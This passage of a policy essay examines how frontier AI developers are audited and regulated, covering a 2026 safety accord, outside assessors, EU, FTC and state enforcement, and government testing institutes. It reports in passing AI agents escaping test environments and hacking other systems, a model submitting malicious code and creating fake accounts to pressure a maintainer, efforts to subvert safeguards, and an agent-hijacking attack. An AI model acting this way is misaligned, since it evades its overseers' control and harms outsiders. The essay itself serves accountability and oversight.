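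- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Legislators need an auditor to verify this more than any other claim, because laws such as SB 53 rely on companies to follow the frameworks they write. The assessors could still find serious problems in the areas they cover. Apollo, for instance, will look for attempts by models to subvert safeguards during internal use, which outsiders can't study without OpenAI's help.

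### What the Accord commits companies to

The Accord describes four layers of protection: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting these layers in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

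The four layers do not include publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring a lenient firm, asking it a narrow question and showing the answer only to the company's directors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord.

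The Accord may still be useful. If a company hires an auditor and an incident later reveals that its controls failed, investigators can ask what the auditor told the board. A director who received a written warning will also find it harder to claim ignorance.

### A handful of assessors

The same few organisations appear in most of these arrangements. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and in early 2026 ran a pilot on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises the companies METR assesses.

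METR's expertise explains much of its popularity, but relying on it so heavily means that everyone misses the problems it misses. Its small staff also limits what it can check. According to Mother Jones, the Hugging Face investigators had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They admitted that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

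Personal and commercial ties are hard to avoid in so small a field. Critics have already raised concerns about an investigator's marriage in the Hugging Face case, and Goodfire has a more directly commercial possible conflict. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that a client might buy for billions has a reason to stay on good terms with that client, even if the client pays nothing for the assessment.

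Disclosure and a clear statement about redactions both help readers judge such ties. METR stated in its pilot report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), that the companies had cut nothing important to the report's conclusions except where it noted otherwise. If a company removed a decisive fact from such a report, METR would have to either point out the gap or make a false statement.

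### Powers that need no consent

Governments can demand some of what assessors have to negotiate for. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

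The Commission may use these powers soon. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's power would be weakest before release, when outsiders also know least about a model.

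The US has no comparable AI law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and force the company to change how it designs its models.

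The FTC can subpoena documents that companies leave out of system cards, including the internal report in the fraud example. It could then compare the 11% figure with the claim "our safest yet" and ask whether the company had misled its customers. But a law against deception works best against companies that make specific promises. The FTC would have a weaker deception case against a developer that published nothing about fraud, although it could still argue that selling the model was unfair.

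States can also sue. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A lawsuit can force a company to give internal records to the other side, but it usually comes after the harm, and a settlement may keep those records from the public.

### Government laboratories that still have to ask

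The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), employ technical staff who test frontier models. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. The scheme Trump created in June 2026 for government testing before release is also voluntary.

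| | Can it demand access? | Can it penalise a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| CAISI | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes, for models the AI Act covers | Yes, by fines or limits on sale |
| FTC | Yes, by subpoena in an investigation | Through enforcement action over unfair or deceptive practices |

Voluntary testing can still find problems. By OpenAI's account, CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. At first CAISI thought attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome the finding, because it could fix the product.

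The British institute has also published findings that embarrassed a developer. In October 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during one of the institute's tests, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The report also reflected badly on the institute, because its own test had affected people outside the test environment.

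An institute that relies on early access may be reluctant to publish a finding that would delay a profitable release, since the company could withhold its next model. CAISI has some protection because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. A company might hesitate to refuse a request from that department. But the same connection gives the administration a way to favour one company or punish another. An institute with a legal right to test every frontier model would depend less on companies' goodwill or the department's leverage.

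### Can companies capture the inspectors?

Government inspectors face several of the pressures that weaken private auditors. They need information from companies, their agencies hire from the same small pool of experts, and they may hope to work for a developer later. Boeing's delegated inspectors and the regulators who overruled state mortgage laws both had legal powers, but officials may not use their right to demand documents, and companies can lobby the politicians who set an agency's budget.

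It is too early to say whether this has happened with AI, because the FTC and the European Commission have not finished their investigations. Dropping an investigation would not by itself show capture, since the evidence might be weak. A better test would be whether officials drop cases despite strong evidence after contact with the company, or treat companies with similar incidents differently.

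Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private audits under public supervision, partly because they doubt that governments can hire enough specialists and want to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen US company auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards. The division is useful because a developer would have to win over both the auditor and the body that inspects it. If the companies' planned standards authority certified the auditors instead, the companies would together regain the control that each had given up.

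### Paying for auditors without choosing them

Pooled funding is affordable. If a full-time audit cost $5 million a year, in line with the estimate for AAL-3, auditing all six signatories of the Accord would cost $30 million a year. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to allied political groups by late September, enough to pay for six years of these audits. A levy based on each developer's revenue or computing power would spare small companies most of the fixed cost.

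Pooling the money would achieve little if developers could still choose their auditors. Random assignment is difficult because there are so few qualified auditors, and an auditor that moved between competitors every year would take their secrets with it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A public body could, for example, assign METR to one developer for three years, Apollo to another, and a specialist in biological weapons to both. The developers could object to a genuine conflict of interest but could not dismiss an auditor for a bad report.

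A second team could repeat one test in five, as in Gujarat. I would be cautious about accuracy bonuses, because paying auditors to agree with each other could discourage them from trying better methods. It would be safer to penalise auditors for leaving out results or reporting tests that nobody ran.

Auditors need a rule for when a company refuses them access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they should draw a negative conclusion if the company has no good reason for refusing. This would turn Grossman's theory about sellers who withhold information into a procedure that doesn't depend on readers being suspicious.

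Legislators also need staff who can understand the reports from auditors and inspectors. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it cut the office's funding. A similar office would make time-pressed aides less dependent on lobbyists for briefings and draft text. A majority that disliked its advice could defund it too, so it would need support from both parties and funding for several years at a time.

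Hiring more staff would not give Congress the developers' unpublished evidence unless the law also let a few of them read the full audit reports under confidentiality rules. Those staff could then tell a bill's sponsor that a model had become worse at resisting fraud in long conversations, without revealing to competitors how the company had built the model.
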